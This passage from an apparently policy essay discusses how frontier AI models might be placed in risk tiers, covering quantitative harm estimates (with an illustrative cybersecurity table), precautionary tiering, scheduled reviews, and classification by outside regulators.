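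Other industries already have such limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the American aviation standard that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In Britain's nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

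*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this approach to hacking. It starts with attackers who use little or no AI, then estimates how far a model increases the number of attacks, their chance of success and the value of the targets. With invented figures, the calculation might look like this:

| | Without AI | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacks attempted each year** | 1,000 | 2,000 |
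| **Chance of success** | 2% | 3% |
| **Damage per successful attack** | $1 million | $1.5 million |
| **Expected damage each year** | $20 million | $90 million |

The model adds $70 million a year in expected damage, though a capability test might show only that it writes better attack code than its predecessor.

The weak point of quantitative risk estimates is their reliance on expert judgment. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) relies on experts to translate benchmark scores into figures such as the chance of success. If their estimates of that chance range from 2.2% to 6%, expected damage ranges from $66 million to $180 million. If the tier boundary were $100 million, an AI model's classification would depend on which expert the developer believed.

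Caputo and colleagues consider cybersecurity a promising field for this method because it has established ways to manage risk and report incidents. They doubt that the method works yet for loss of control over an AI system, and they consider damage to fundamental rights inherently hard to quantify. For such risks they would use detailed scenarios, and fall back on capability tiers only if scenarios also failed.

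Tiers based on harm would still move. Expected damage would fall if hospitals improved their defences and rise if a new jailbreak spread. These are good reasons for a model to change tier, and outsiders could see which estimate had changed. The method also accounts for several tools used together, if whoever builds the scenario thinks to include them.

### When a developer cannot rule out the danger

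Anthropic strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 before it was sure that the model had crossed a threshold, and OpenAI did the same for GPT-6 Astra. This precautionary method generally puts a model in the higher tier unless good evidence shows that it belongs in the lower one. It changes a developer's incentives, because an inconclusive test no longer makes a release easier.

The main weakness of placing models in a higher tier as a precaution is that developers can rule out fewer dangerous capabilities as models improve. Anthropic wrote of Opus 4.6 that confidently ruling out the next thresholds was "becoming increasingly difficult". If every new model goes into the higher tier, that tier no longer separates the more dangerous models from the less dangerous ones. Precaution also requires suitable safeguards to be ready in time.

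Caputo and colleagues suggest a more measured version, in which each tier has a safety buffer that is wider where measurements are less accurate and where the risk is more severe. A developer could then narrow its buffer by improving its tests. Precaution is easiest to maintain when the burden is small. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote the sabotage report that the higher tier would have required, which mostly took staff time. Halting development is a far greater burden, and gives a company a much stronger reason to decide that it can rule the danger out after all.

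### Review dates, published examples and outside judges

Scheduled reviews deal with outdated baselines and tests, and make it harder for a company to revise a rule only when the rule gets in its way. Caputo and colleagues propose classifying a model repeatedly, from before training until after release, and again when the threat changes, such as when someone discovers a new jailbreak. The extra reviews are needed because models and attacks can change a great deal between fixed dates. A promise to review is weak if missing the review has no consequences. OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, then released Astra without doing so.

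Published examples help users and classifiers more than a general definition does. Few people would have guessed from the phrase "dual use" that Anthropic's July list allowed reverse-engineering malware but not debugging it. Examples cannot reveal a user's purpose, and a malicious user can copy the wording of a permitted request. But published examples leave a dated record, so outsiders could compare Anthropic's July and October terms and ask why some work had changed category.

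Classification by an outside body addresses commercial pressure most directly. Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) proposes tiers based on how many of three traits a system has to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A company could release a system with two of these traits only after national authorities approved the company's risk estimate. A system with all three would need an approved safety plan before training and, before release, formal proof that it met requirements such as controllability. Counting traits is simple but crude, since two systems with the same traits could differ greatly in the information about pathogens they can provide.

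Support for outside checks has since grown. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November California proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI labs. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Microsoft wants governments to build on industry practice and involve industry experts from the start, but says governments should keep authority over the requirements. Governments need that expertise, but relying on it risks regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the companies they oversee.

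A government agency would also face pressure, and the June order on Fable 5 left the government's motives in doubt. An outside body classifying capabilities would need to be independent of both ministers and developers, with criteria that a company could read before training its next model.
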